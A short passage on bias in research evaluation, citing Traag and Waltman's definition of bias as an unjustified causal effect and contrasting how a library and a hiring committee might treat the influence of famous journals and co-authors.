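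The choice of what to remove is partly ethical. Traag and Waltman define bias as a direct causal effect that people consider unjustified, and they stress that we cannot determine from data whether an effect is justified. A library deciding which papers its readers will want may accept that a famous journal brings attention, but a committee comparing two applicants may object to that effect and to the influence of famous co-authors. Correcting for venue alone would leave the co-authors' influence in the score.
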